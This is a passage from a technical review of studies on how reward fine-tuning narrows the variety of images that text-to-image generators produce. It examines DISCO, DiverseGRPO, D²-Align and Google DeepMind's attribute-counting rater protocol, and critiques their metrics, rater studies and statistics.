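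GIS depends on how many faces go into the pool. Base Flux scored between 58.8% and 67.8% on each quarter of the prompts, but only 50.5% on all of them together, presumably because a face is more likely to have a match in a larger pool.

Borse and colleagues also added the parts of DISCO one by one to Krea, a model related to Flux:

| Training | Right number of people | UFA | GIS | HPSv2 (quality) |
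|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.6% | 45.8% | 50.6% | 31.2 |
| Face term within an image | 66.2% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 31.7 |
| + group term | 67.3% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 32.0 |
| + count term | 81.1% | 83.2% | 68.3% | 31.9 |
| + quality term | 79.2% | 82.6% | 73.7% | 32.4 |
| + gradual start | 83.5% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 32.2 |

In the second row, rewarding different faces within an image raised UFA by 33 points but hardly changed GIS. The model had stopped repeating faces within an image and was repeating them across images instead.

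Image quality held up by the measures used. Krea's HPSv2 score rose by one point, and Flux did slightly better than before on a general test of how well images match complex prompts. However, HPSv2 is an earlier relative of the reward model used in training, so it may share its biases. It can also miss visible faults. Borse and colleagues describe the unnatural grids as a problem of the version without the quality term, yet that version scored 31.9, above the base model's 31.2. (In a similar test on Flux, the score did fall when they removed the quality term.)

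### Twenty-two pairs of images

For the rater study, Borse and colleagues collected 22 pairs of images, each with one from DISCO and one from base Flux, covering a range of group sizes and prompt types. Twenty-five participants saw each pair without the models' names and chose the image whose faces were less similar. They report that the participants' collective choices had a correlation of 1.0 with the images' UFA scores and 0.91 with mean pairwise similarity, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces in an image.

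UFA gives a single image either a pass or a fail, and the participants' collective choice also has only two values. If the researchers correlated these directly, a correlation of 1.0 means that in all 22 pairs, participants collectively chose an image without duplicate faces over one with duplicates.

Random pairs would be very unlikely to give that result. Nearly half of base Flux's test images passed UFA, and almost all of DISCO's did, so in nearly half of random pairs both images would pass and UFA couldn't tell them apart. At those rates, the chance that all 22 random pairs would contain exactly one passing image is below one in a million. The result would be more likely if most pairs showed large groups, but the researchers probably either chose pairs with a clear contrast or calculated the correlation in another way. They don't explain how they chose the pairs or calculated the correlation.

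The 0.91 doesn't show that mean similarity agrees with people less well than UFA does. A continuous score can't correlate perfectly with a binary choice, even if the chosen image always scores better. If this is a Pearson correlation, 0.91 would put the average scores of the chosen and rejected images more than four within-group standard deviations apart. With a gap that wide, almost any sensible measure of facial similarity would have agreed with the participants.

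Even with 22 correct answers out of 22, the true rate of agreement on similar pairs could be as low as about 87%. The paper reports only the participants' collective choices, so it's unclear whether they were nearly unanimous or sometimes split 13 to 12.

DISCO trains on ArcFace similarities and UFA is computed from them too, so the model could have learned to produce faces that ArcFace scores as different but people see as alike. This is a serious worry, but participants' choices are good evidence that it didn't happen on a large scale. The choices are weaker evidence about faces alone, because DISCO also made people's clothes and body types more varied. Participants had to judge the faces, but people in matching shirts may still have looked more alike to them.

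A harder test would compare two versions of DISCO. The versions of Krea trained on the most similar pair and on the average of all pairs had UFAs of 80.1% and 77.8%. The rater study can't show whether people would notice or care about a difference that small.

### The same face in the next image

The participants judged faces within one image, so their choices don't show whether the same people reappear in images made with other seeds. Suppose a model draws the same four faces in every picture of four fishermen. Each image would pass UFA, and a rater would see four different men. Over 100 such images, GIS would be 1%, because the model drew four different people where the prompts asked for 400.

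Krea partly showed this pattern when its training rewarded only differences within an image. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed a similar pattern without DISCO. Its UFA was 78.3% when the prompt gave each person an ethnicity and 41.5% when the prompt included nothing about variety, while its GIS was about 56% in both cases. One would expect this if the model reused a few stock faces for each ethnicity from picture to picture.

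A grid of single portraits, all generated from one prompt with different seeds, would reveal this. UFA can't measure repetition within a portrait of one person, but mean pairwise similarity could be computed across the grid. If the model had only four stock faces, most grids of four would contain a repeat. Raters would also compare the same number of faces in every grid, whereas a picture of seven people gives them far more faces to compare than a picture of two.

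*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measures ArcFace similarity in this way across ten seeds and takes high similarity as a sign that the outputs have converged on one identity. Running the same calculation on a base model and its tuned version would show whether fine-tuning had made the faces more alike.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to the missing rater study. It compares Flux with four reward-tuned versions, using portraits whose prompts vary in age, ethnicity, gender and facial features. GRPO training made faces more alike with only one of the two rewards tested. The mean ArcFace similarity between portraits was 0.280 for base Flux, and training on HPSv2.1 alone raised it to 0.348 with DanceGRPO and 0.391 with Flow-GRPO. When the reward also included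 CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, the figures were 0.252 and 0.276, slightly below base Flux.

Twenty evaluators then judged 20 sets of these portraits, choosing the model that best reflected the requested variety and avoided repetition. The paper's own method, D²-Align, got 35.2% of the choices, and the runner-up, SRPO, got about 23%. Random choices among the five models would give each 20%. Among the models trained on HPSv2.1 alone, these two methods also had the lowest facial similarity, at 0.251 and 0.259.

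But the prompts differed within each set. A model that ignored "elderly" and "with a big nose" would do badly, while one that followed every description could do well even if it drew the same elderly woman for every seed. The question also combined following the prompts with avoiding repetition, so the votes don't measure either one separately.

### Different faces from the same group

A test for repeated identities doesn't measure demographic diversity, so a set of nine young White men with distinct faces would pass. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of generated faces, found that when prompts didn't specify demographics, all the models over-represented people under 40, and most over-represented people estimated to be White.

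Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, make this objection to DISCO, which they say uses facial similarity as a stand-in for demographic diversity. Their method steers each person in a picture separately towards a randomly chosen race and gender. In 65 sessions, raters compared its images with those of the base model and four other methods, without knowing which method had made which image. They answered "Which image shows more diversity in race and gender?" and could call the images about equal.

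The new method won 88% to 90% of these comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. Agreement between raters, which the AIG and ImageReFL studies don't report, was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Krippendorff's alpha). Against the base model, the new method won 88.5% on diversity but 47.4% on overall preference. As with ImageReFL, asking people only which image they preferred would have missed a difference in diversity that they could easily see.

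This study also used single images of several people. One competing method, Embedding Arithmetic, pushes everyone in a picture towards the same group. On Flux, it cut the racial imbalance over all images from 0.748 to 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, but diversity within an image fell from 0.524 to 0.285. Raters saw one picture at a time from each method, so they could notice the uniformity within it but not the balance across pictures. If they had seen a grid of single portraits instead, they could have noticed the balance but not the uniformity.

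Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, use a reward that does apply across images. It finds the best example in a set of images for each type of appearance they want represented, then adds up the scores of those examples. Another example of the same type adds nothing unless it beats the current best. They report gains in the variety of perceived appearance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux, according to three automatic evaluators.

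In an earlier study, *Generalized People Diversity* (2024), annotators in Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines compared sets of nine pictures of people, with one annotator from each region per comparison. They said whether one set was more, less or equally diverse from a social and cultural point of view. The study compared ways of selecting images rather than a base model and a tuned one, but raters could answer the same question about two grids of portraits. They would need a separate question about repeated faces, because a grid can include every group and still repeat the same face within each group.

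## DiverseGRPO: mode collapse measured without raters

DISCO rewards a picture partly for showing faces unlike those in other pictures made from the same prompt. In *DiverseGRPO* (December 2025), Liu, Huang and colleagues reward differences in a picture's whole appearance, and they report that this slows the loss of variety during training. (The first author is Henglin Liu; Jie Liu led the work on Flow-GRPO.) Their evidence consists of automatic scores and example images, with no judgments by raters.

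In *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already used a reward based on several images at once to counter biases in generated images, such as those of gender and age.

### What GRPO compares

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that Flow-GRPO applied to flow matching models. DanceGRPO later extended it to large and varied sets of prompts, according to *Beyond the Dirac Delta*. GRPO computes an image's advantage as the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below its group's average.

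Suppose four images get rewards of 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.2. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the denoising steps that led to the fourth image more likely and those that led to the first less likely. To keep each update small, the algorithm stops adjusting a step's probability once it has changed by more than 0.01%, the limit Liu and colleagues chose.

If the rewards had been 3.98, 4.00, 4.00 and 4.02, the advantages would have been the same. GRPO therefore pushes as hard for a trivial difference in reward as for a large one, and it doesn't ease off when a model's images start to look alike and their rewards get closer together.

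### The growth equation

To explain why collapse happens, Liu and colleagues divide the images for a prompt into visual types. If type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the output and has an average reward of $\bar r_k$, they propose that its share changes during training as

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\left(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\right)$$

The sum is the average reward over everything the model currently makes. A type that scores above the average becomes more common, which raises the average, and types that were once above it can then fall below. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe competing species.

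If the rewards stay fixed, the equation has a simple solution in which each share is proportional to $w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t}$. For four equally common types with the rewards above, it gives these shares (the units of time are arbitrary):

| Training time | Type rated 3.8 | Each type rated 4.0 | Type rated 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 20% | 53% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 78% |
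| 20 | under 0.1% | 2% | 96% |

Liu and colleagues state the equation without deriving it from GRPO, and several of its assumptions don't hold in practice.

The equation uses raw rewards, whereas GRPO divides by their standard deviation. With two types and no variation in reward within either, this division cancels out the size of the gap between them, so a type that scores 0.02 higher would take over as fast as one that scores 0.2 higher. Real rewards do vary within a type, which makes small gaps less powerful than in this example, but the equation probably still understates how quickly GRPO can amplify a slight preference.

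It also treats each type's average reward as fixed, but training improves the images within a type, so a type that starts with a lower average reward could catch up if the network keeps producing it for long enough. Nor can each type's share necessarily move independently, as it assumes, because a single network makes every type. A change that favours glossy fishermen on piers may also favour glossy fishermen in boats.

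The equation also leaves out chance. A type with a 1% share appears in only 18% of groups of 20 images, and training can't reinforce an image that the model didn't generate. Two types with equal rewards would keep the same ratio under the equation, but in real training chance could favour either one.

The equation also leaves out the KL penalty. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ and the same fixed rewards, the best possible mix gives each type a share proportional to $w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k/\beta}$. This is the same as the solution above with $t = 1/\beta$, so a penalty of 0.2 would keep the model at the mix in the table's second row, however long it trained. The equation predicts collapse to one type under long training without a penalty, and either a penalty or stopping early can prevent it.

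Tan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They show that each update moves the model towards a target distribution in which every image's previous probability is multiplied by $e^{A}$, where $A$ is the advantage. Repeating that multiplication is a step-by-step version of the growth equation.

They also explain why policy entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's choices are, can't warn of diversity loss in flow matching models with added randomness. Researchers often monitor it when training language models. In these flow matching models, each denoising step draws the next picture from a normal distribution. Training moves the distribution's mean, but the noise schedule fixes its spread, so the entropy can't change. Tan and colleagues found that it stayed constant during training while the images became less varied, both in raw pixels and in the reward model's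 features.

### A bonus for rare types

If rewarding images one at a time causes the collapse, one remedy is to make the reward depend on the rest of the group. DiverseGRPO does this in four steps:

1. Generate a group of $N$ images for one prompt.
2. Measure the DreamSim distance $d_{ij}$ between every pair. DreamSim is a network designed to match human judgments of visual similarity.
3. Convert each distance into a similarity, $e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2}$, and use these to sort the images into clusters.
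4. Give each image a bonus that depends on the size of its cluster, and add it to the quality score.

For an image with quality score $Q_i$ in a cluster of $n_k$ images, the total reward is

$$R_i = Q_i + \beta\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}$$

where $\beta$ now sets the weight of the bonus. GRPO then computes the advantages from these totals.

Suppose eight of ten pictures of a fisherman show him on a pier and two show him in a boat, and the reward model scores the pier pictures 4.2 and the boat pictures 4.0. With $\beta = 0.7$, the bonuses are 0.78 and 1.57, so the totals are 4.98 and 5.57, and training favours the boats. As boats become more common, their bonus shrinks, and the mix settles at about 60% piers and 40% boats. Under the original equation, every picture would have ended up showing a pier.

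The bonus depends only on how rare an image is. An image of a fisherman with three arms, if it were alone in its cluster, would get the largest bonus in the group, and only a low quality score could stop training from reinforcing it. The balance between bonus and quality score is therefore important, but it is hard to work out from the paper. Liu and colleagues list $\beta$ as 0.7 in their settings but discuss values of 3 and 5 when they test its effect. They report PickScore on a scale where their models score about 0.88 and differ by thousandths. If they trained on that scale, the bonus would outweigh most differences in quality even at $\beta = 0.7$.

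DiverseGRPO gives one example of the bonus's effect. At training step 720, the model produced a rare side view of an elephant. The clustering picked it out, and the model continued to produce side views later in training, with better quality.

### Protecting the early steps

DiverseGRPO also keeps the model close to its base during the early denoising steps. To see which steps matter most for variety, Liu and colleagues had images share the first part of the denoising process, then denoised them separately and measured how similar the results were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Annealed Importance Guidance and ImageReFL also rely on the large effect of early steps on diversity.

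The usual KL penalty is weakest in exactly those steps. If $\bar x_\theta$ and $\bar x_{\text{ref}}$ are the average next pictures under the tuned and base models, the penalty for a step of length $\Delta t$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \bar x_\theta - \bar x_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

The noise level $\sigma_t^2$ is proportional to $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a finished image). It is 81 times larger at $t = 0.9$ than at $t = 0.1$, so the penalty for the same shift is 81 times smaller near the start, when the model determines the composition.

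Liu and colleagues drop the denominator and penalise $\tfrac12\lVert \bar x_\theta - \bar x_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$, but only on the first four steps. Training used ten steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and six for Flux, so the penalty covered two thirds of Flux's steps.

### The scores

Liu and colleagues compared DiverseGRPO with Flow-GRPO on two generators and two reward models. Each cell gives the score for Flow-GRPO and then for DiverseGRPO:

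| Generator and reward | DreamSim distance | FID (lower is better) | BeyondFID | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.1278 → 0.1517 | 56.2 → 43.1 | 0.0667 → 0.1895 | 1.365 → 1.401 | 0.8809 → 0.8837 |
| Flux, PickScore | 0.1382 → 0.1575 | 68.7 → 62.5 | 0.0766 → 0.1059 | 1.350 → 1.396 | 0.8750 → 0.8779 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.1625 → 0.1851 | 34.0 → 29.8 | 0.0971 → 0.1646 | 1.304 → 1.324 | 0.8445 → 0.8462 |

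DreamSim distance rose by about 19%, 14% and 14%, and the quality scores barely moved. That is a good result on its face, since variety usually costs some reward. (For the model trained on HPSv3, though, the results don't include the HPSv3 score, so the bonus may have cost some of the reward that the model was trained to raise.)

DiverseGRPO uses DreamSim both to shape the reward and to measure success. Training rewarded the model for making images that fall into small DreamSim clusters, and the headline result is that its images are further apart by DreamSim. The model could have achieved this partly by varying features that affect DreamSim distances but that people don't notice. DreamSim's link to human judgments makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because reward models also learn from human judgments and training still exploits their flaws.

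Liu and colleagues also use FID, BeyondFID and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, to compare the tuned model's images with the base model's. All three scores improved, but they don't establish that people would find the images more varied. The constraint on early steps directly trains the model to stay near its base, so one would expect its images to resemble the base model's more closely in any case. Every diversity score in the comparison is therefore closely related to something that DiverseGRPO trains for and the baseline does not.

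Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty because the penalty slows quality improvement so much that they thought a direct comparison infeasible. Their reason is understandable, but they ended up comparing a method that has two safeguards against diversity loss with one that has none. The Flow-GRPO researchers had already found that the KL penalty preserved variety at nearly the same final reward. Training Flow-GRPO with the penalty for longer would have shown whether DiverseGRPO is better or only faster.

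A further test separates the effects of the two safeguards. By the paper's own measures, at least, the constraint alone increased diversity, and adding the bonus increased it further.

The results also have no row for the base models, so the final scores don't show how much of the original variety is left. Liu and colleagues say that diversity falls more slowly with their method, which suggests that it still falls.

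The example images in the DiverseGRPO paper do seem to show a real difference. For the prompt "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", Flow-GRPO gave nearly the same expression and viewpoint each time, while DiverseGRPO varied the style. But the researchers chose the examples, and a few prompts aren't enough to tell how often a viewer would notice the difference.

### A human evaluation on the project page

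The DiverseGRPO project page reports a human preference evaluation that is not in the December 2025 paper. The evaluation favoured DiverseGRPO on image quality and diversity, with separate results for style and content diversity.

The page shows the results in a chart without explaining who the raters were, what question they answered or how many images they saw at once, so readers can't tell whether people judged sets of images from one prompt or single images from many. The evaluation is some evidence that the DreamSim gains are visible, but it isn't enough to estimate how visible they are.

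### GRPO studies that did ask people about sets

Most papers on reward fine-tuning support claims about diversity with distances between image features. For example, Kang and colleagues used LPIPS and DreamSim, and Kim and colleagues used DINO. Tan and colleagues' method risks the same circularity as DiverseGRPO, because for some models it computes its added reward for variety from PickScore's features. But it also won 82% of their volunteers' votes on diversity, which a flaw in an automatic score can't explain.

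*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* provides the most informative votes on GRPO itself, because its raters also saw images from the base model. The study's four parts, all judged in the same way, covered the portraits already described, artistic style, layout and tone (brightness, contrast and saturation).

The researchers also designed an automatic score for each part. The style score estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images cover. The tone score adds up the standard deviations of brightness, contrast and saturation. Unlike DreamSim in DiverseGRPO, neither score was part of the training reward.

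| Model | Votes on style | Style score | Votes on tone | Tone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux (base model) | 18.2% | 0.179 | 26.7% | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | about 13% | 0.130 | 10.3% | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 8.6% | 0.044 | 7.7% | 0.168 |
| SRPO | about 23% | 0.234 | about 22% | 0.352 |
| D²-Align (the paper's method) | 37.3% | 0.253 | 33.7% | 0.412 |

(DanceGRPO's share on style and SRPO's on tone are what remains after subtracting the others from 100%. The scores are for models trained on HPSv2.1 alone, and the description of the study doesn't specify whether raters saw those models or versions trained with CLIP as well.)

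Flow-GRPO got less than half as many votes as its base model on style and less than a third as many on tone, although its HPSv2.1 reward had risen from 0.310 to 0.367, the highest of the five. The studies of Annealed Importance Guidance, ImageReFL and DiverseGRPO did not make this comparison. It is direct evidence that people see tuned models as worse than the base model on style and tone.

It is less clear what "this respect" means. As with the portraits, a model could lose votes either by not following its prompts or by producing similar images, and Flow-GRPO had become worse at following prompts. Its score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. When judging sameness across prompts, failing to produce the requested style and repeating one style are nearly the same fault. But the votes don't show how much the images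 would vary if someone entered one prompt with several seeds.

Layout comes closest to that case. Its score measures how much the positions of objects, such as the boats in "three boats", overlap across images from the same prompt. Flow-GRPO lowered the score from 0.563 to 0.389, and D²-Align got the most votes on layout.

The voting format also limits what the shares show, because evaluators picked one winner from five and a model that always came second would get no votes. The two GRPO models trained for 300 steps, while D²-Align's generator trained for 20. Steps aren't equivalent across the methods, but some of the gap may reflect how far each model had moved from its base.

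*It's Never Too Late*, a paper from outside reinforcement learning, has a cleaner design. Its method searches for starting noise that makes a group of images more varied according to an automatic score such as DINO distance. As with DiverseGRPO, this left open whether people would see the variety that the score had rewarded. The study asked raters "which grid of images has higher variety?" for 80 prompts, each naming a single object. The paper's method had the highest win rate on all three generators tested.

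The same test would suit DiverseGRPO. At ten votes per prompt, comparing its grids with Flow-GRPO's would take 800 votes, and comparing them with the base model's would take another 800. *iADD* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for diffusion models, reports human preferences by prompt. Reporting these votes the same way would show whether the gain is widespread or comes from a few subjects.

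## Google DeepMind's test: naming the attribute and counting its values

Most of the rater studies so far asked which set was more varied and let people decide what counted as variety. Albuquerque and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked about one attribute at a time, such as the colour of apples or the material of chairs, and had raters count its values before choosing a set. They also tested the question on image sets whose right answer they had fixed in advance, as Tevet and Berant had done with sentences. They didn't study reward fine-tuning, so their work matters here mainly for its method.

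### One attribute at a time

Albuquerque and colleagues call a set of images perfectly diverse if every value of every attribute appears in at least one image. A bottle, for example, might be glass, plastic or metal, cylindrical or square, and open or closed. Three images could cover all seven values: a closed cylindrical glass bottle, an open square plastic one and a closed cylindrical metal one.

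The researchers consider this ideal unattainable for real images, partly because combinations multiply (the bottle already has 12). Their definition doesn't require every combination, but their other reasons hold. Real objects have far more than three attributes, and some attributes vary continuously. The researchers therefore ask separately about only the few attributes that matter most for each concept. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of automatic measures, which either need a reference set or don't specify the kind of diversity they measure.

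In the final version of the test, a rater does the following:

1. Look at two sets of eight images side by side, with the concept and the attribute named on the screen, such as "animal" and "background".
2. Count the different backgrounds in the left set, then in the right set.
3. Choose an answer: left more diverse, right more diverse, equally diverse, or unable to answer.

The instructions tell raters to base the choice on their counts. The generator's prompt, which might be just "An image of an apple", doesn't ask for variety, so the counts show how much a model varies the colour of its apples by default.

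### Image sets with a known answer

To check whether raters answer such questions correctly, Albuquerque and colleagues built what they call a golden set from ten pairs of a concept and an attribute. The pairs included flowers and their colour, animals and their background, and buildings and their style. For each pair, the researchers listed eight kinds of the concept and eight values of the attribute. They then used Imagen 3, a Google generator, to make 24 pictures from prompts such as "A photorealistic image of a yellow begonia". For flowers, the pictures form three sets of eight:

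- roses in eight different colours
- eight kinds of flower, all red
- eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour

If the question is about colour, the right answers follow from the prompts. The roses are more varied than the red flowers, and so is the mixed set. The roses and the mixed set tie, with eight colours each. (The paper says at one point that the second and third sets should tie, but that must be a slip, because it also expects the third to beat the second.)

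*RA-ClipScore* (2026) instead gave its raters nine real images from the training data as a standard. Its 29 participants chose which of two generators' sets of nine was closer to the real images in diversity, and their overall agreement was 72.9%. Raters can see from real images how much variety to expect, which they can't learn from a count. For example, eight yellow bananas are less of a failure than eight yellow cars because real bananas vary less in color.

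### Why raters scored 30% without the attribute

When the screen named only the concept, raters matched the answer key in 30.0% of comparisons between sets of four and 26.7% between sets of eight. Albuquerque and colleagues call this chance level. Random choices would match the key 33% of the time if raters never picked "unable to answer", and 25% if they picked all four options equally often.

But a careful viewer could do just as badly. Someone who sees only the word "flower" might reasonably count kinds of flower, or might weigh up everything that varies:

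| Comparison | Answer key (colour) | Rater who counts kinds of flower | Rater who weighs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roses in eight colours, or eight kinds in red | Roses | Red flowers | Could go either way |
| Mixed set, or eight kinds in red | Mixed set | Equal | Mixed set |
| Mixed set, or roses in eight colours | Equal | Mixed set | Mixed set |

The rater who counts kinds of flower gets all three wrong, while the rater who weighs everything gets one or two right. A group with both kinds of rater could easily average 30% without anyone guessing or overlooking anything. Albuquerque and colleagues also think that unguided raters probably mixed up the concept and the attribute. The low scores therefore show that the question was ambiguous, not that people couldn't see the variety.

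The paper gives only an overall accuracy for each condition. Separate figures for the three comparisons would help show whether raters were guessing or reading the question differently. Raters who guessed would do equally badly on all three, while raters who weighed everything would nearly always get the second one right.

The golden set also contains nothing like the output of a collapsed model. Even its least varied sets show eight different flowers or eight different animals. If raters compared eight nearly identical red roses with the mixed set, they would judge the mixed set more diverse whether they counted colours, kinds or both.

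### What this means for questions about diversity in general

The studies of Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG) and ImageReFL asked raters about diversity in general, although Sorokin and colleagues listed content, colour and composition as things to consider. The golden-set result doesn't undermine their findings. Severe diversity loss usually affects pose, background and colour together, so raters who care about different attributes will still choose the same set. In the AIG study, one method received 80% of the votes on diversity, which would be unlikely if people had answered at random.

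The ambiguity limits what the votes mean. ImageReFL's 74% win rate doesn't show whether its rows varied more in colour, layout or faces. Some annotators may have voted against it because they noticed a way in which plain ReFL's row was actually more varied.

A general question is least useful when fine-tuning narrows one attribute and leaves another unchanged or widens it. Suppose a tuned model gives every fisherman the same face but puts him in more settings than the base model did. Raters could reasonably disagree about which model is more varied. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how generators depict abstract concepts, calls a similar problem pseudo-diversity, where the pictures differ on the surface but use the same visual metaphor. Users also differ in what they want to vary. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) showed people images for a prompt about a table with laptops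 and books. One person asked for different camera angles and another for different ethnicities.

When researchers name the attribute, raters can report only on what the researchers thought to ask about. It would have been hard to predict, for example, that a ReFL-tuned model would put the same spots of light in its backgrounds. A study of reward fine-tuning could ask the general question first, to catch faults that nobody expected, and then ask about a few named attributes, such as style, face, pose and background, to find out which had lost variety.

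### Why naming the attribute wasn't enough for eight images

With the attribute named, accuracy rose to 82.5% for sets of four but only to 53.3% for sets of eight. The second figure suggests that raters made mistakes even in seemingly easy comparisons, where one set had eight values of the attribute and the other had one. If the three kinds of comparison were equally common, raters chose correctly in at most 80% of these easy cases, and they reached 80% only if they got every tie wrong.

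Counting raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9%, which makes sense because a rater who has to report the number of colours must check every flower and can't rely on an overall impression. The raters' final choices correlated at 0.88 with the answers their counts implied. Since the instructions told raters to use their counts, this correlation mainly shows that they followed the instructions, though Albuquerque and colleagues take it as confirmation that counting guided the choice.

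The paper doesn't report how many judgments these percentages come from. Ten pairs with three comparisons each would make 30 comparisons, and 30.0%, 26.7% and 53.3% match 9, 8 and 16 out of 30, so those conditions may have had only one judgment per comparison. A result of 82.5% requires at least 40 judgments, and 77.9% requires at least 68. If the judgments were independent, chance would rarely produce the gap between four and eight images or the gain from counting, even with so few judgments. The paper describes these raters as human experts, so people with less practice might score lower.

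Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key, which assumes that Imagen 3 followed every prompt and that the differences are visible. In one set of chairs meant to show eight materials, all the annotators counted only three or four, and the researchers agreed on a second look that the chairs were visually similar. The list of materials for containers includes both porcelain and ceramic, and both metal and stainless steel, so a careful rater could count six materials there. Miscounts like these won't often reverse a comparison between eight values and one, but they can easily make two sets with the same number of values seem to differ.

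Naming the attribute helps raters know what to look for, but they still have to decide when two shades of purple are different colours. Arora and Zhang had the same difficulty when they asked people to find duplicate faces.

### What a count can and can't detect

Sets of four were easier to judge, but Albuquerque and colleagues used sets of eight in the main study. In choosing a size, they had to weigh rater fatigue against the needs of automatic measures, some of which work better on larger sets. Larger sets also reveal more about the model. If a model draws from $V$ equally likely values of an attribute, the average number of different values in a set of $n$ images is

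$$V\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^n\right]$$

For a few values of $V$, this gives:

| Colours the model uses equally often | Average count in four images | Average count in eight images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 6.7 |

In a set of four images, a model with 20 colours shows about one more colour than a model with four colours. In a set of eight, it shows about three more, so the larger set is worth using if raters can count its colours accurately.

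A count also ignores how often each value appears. A set of seven red apples and one green apple has two colours, and so does a set of four red and four green. If apples of the same colour counted as identical and apples of different colours as completely dissimilar, the Vendi Score would be 1.46 for the first set and 2 for the second. Frequency matters for detecting partial collapse, where a model still occasionally produces its rarer types.

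*GRADE* (2024) avoids the problem by having a vision-language model label images one at a time, then calculating how evenly the labels are spread. To check the model's labels, workers looked at one image with a question such as "What is the shape of the cake?" and chose from a list of possible answers. Each label describes a single image, but a set of identical labels still reveals diversity loss because the labels record whether each cake was round or square. Identical ratings of 4.2 could hide that loss because they don't record the shape.

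### The main study

For the main study, the researchers asked a version of Gemini to list everyday concepts, each paired with an attribute that ought to vary. They removed five pairs that would be hard to categorise, such as food and its cuisine. The final list has 86 pairs and covers food and drink, nature, and human-made objects.

The researchers compared five generators: Google's Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and Flux 1.1 from Black Forest Labs. Each model made 20 images per prompt, and the researchers drew ten random sets of eight from these. The study covered all ten pairings of the models, and five raters judged each comparison.

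This design implies 43,000 judgments (86 concepts × 10 pairings × 10 comparisons × 5 raters). The paper reports 24,591 from 20 annotators, including the pilot runs, and doesn't explain the difference. Some concepts may have had fewer than ten comparisons, or some comparisons fewer than five raters.

A judgment with the final template took 32 seconds on average. At that rate, comparing one tuned model with its base model on all 86 pairs would take 4,300 judgments and about 38 hours of raters' time.

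Agreement between raters was above 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha for every pair of models, compared with 0.73 when Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön asked about race and gender. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) had criticised recent papers for not analysing the quality of their annotations. High agreement makes the annotations a better standard for testing software (the best versions of the Vendi Score matched them about 65% of the time), but it doesn't prove that the raters were right. For example, the annotators who counted three or four types of chair largely agreed with one another and disagreed with the key.

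### From votes to a ranking

The researchers first took the raters' most common answer for each comparison. They then combined the comparisons for each concept, such as apples or bridges, into one result, so a pair of models had at most one winner per concept.

The second step is important because the sets overlap. Two random sets of eight drawn from the same 20 images share 3.2 images on average, and more than 99% of such pairs share at least one. If a model's 20 apples happened to be unusually varied, most of its ten sets would tend to be more varied too. Treating the ten comparisons as independent would therefore exaggerate the evidence. Combining them by concept avoids this but discards information, since a model that wins six comparisons out of ten gets the same credit as one that wins all ten.

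To decide whether one model was better than another, Albuquerque and colleagues used a two-sided binomial test. If two models were equally varied, each should win a concept about as often as a fair coin lands heads. With $n$ concepts and $w$ wins for the model that is ahead, the probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=w}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

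The difference counts as significant if $p$ is below 0.05. With 86 concepts and no ties, 52 wins give a $p$ of about 0.07 and 53 wins give about 0.04, so a model needs at least 53 wins, or 62% of the concepts. The paper doesn't explain how the test treats concepts with no winner. If 26 of the 86 concepts were ties and the researchers left them out, a model would need 39 wins out of the remaining 60.

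The same formula shows why the number of concepts matters. Albuquerque and colleagues repeated their tests after randomly removing concepts:

| Number of concepts | Wins needed, without ties | Share of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 53 | 62% |
| 74 | 46 | 62% |
| 64 | 41 | 64% |
| 54 | 35 | 65% |
| 24 | 18 | 75% |

None of their conclusions changed with 74 concepts. With fewer concepts, some differences were no longer significant, as expected from the higher thresholds.

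Even the full set can miss a moderate difference. If one model were truly more varied on 60% of concepts, it would reach the required 53 wins only about 42% of the time, compared with about 96% if it were more varied on 70%. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally varied. Running ten tests also makes a false positive more likely, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting for this. A simple correction would raise the requirement from 53 wins to 57.

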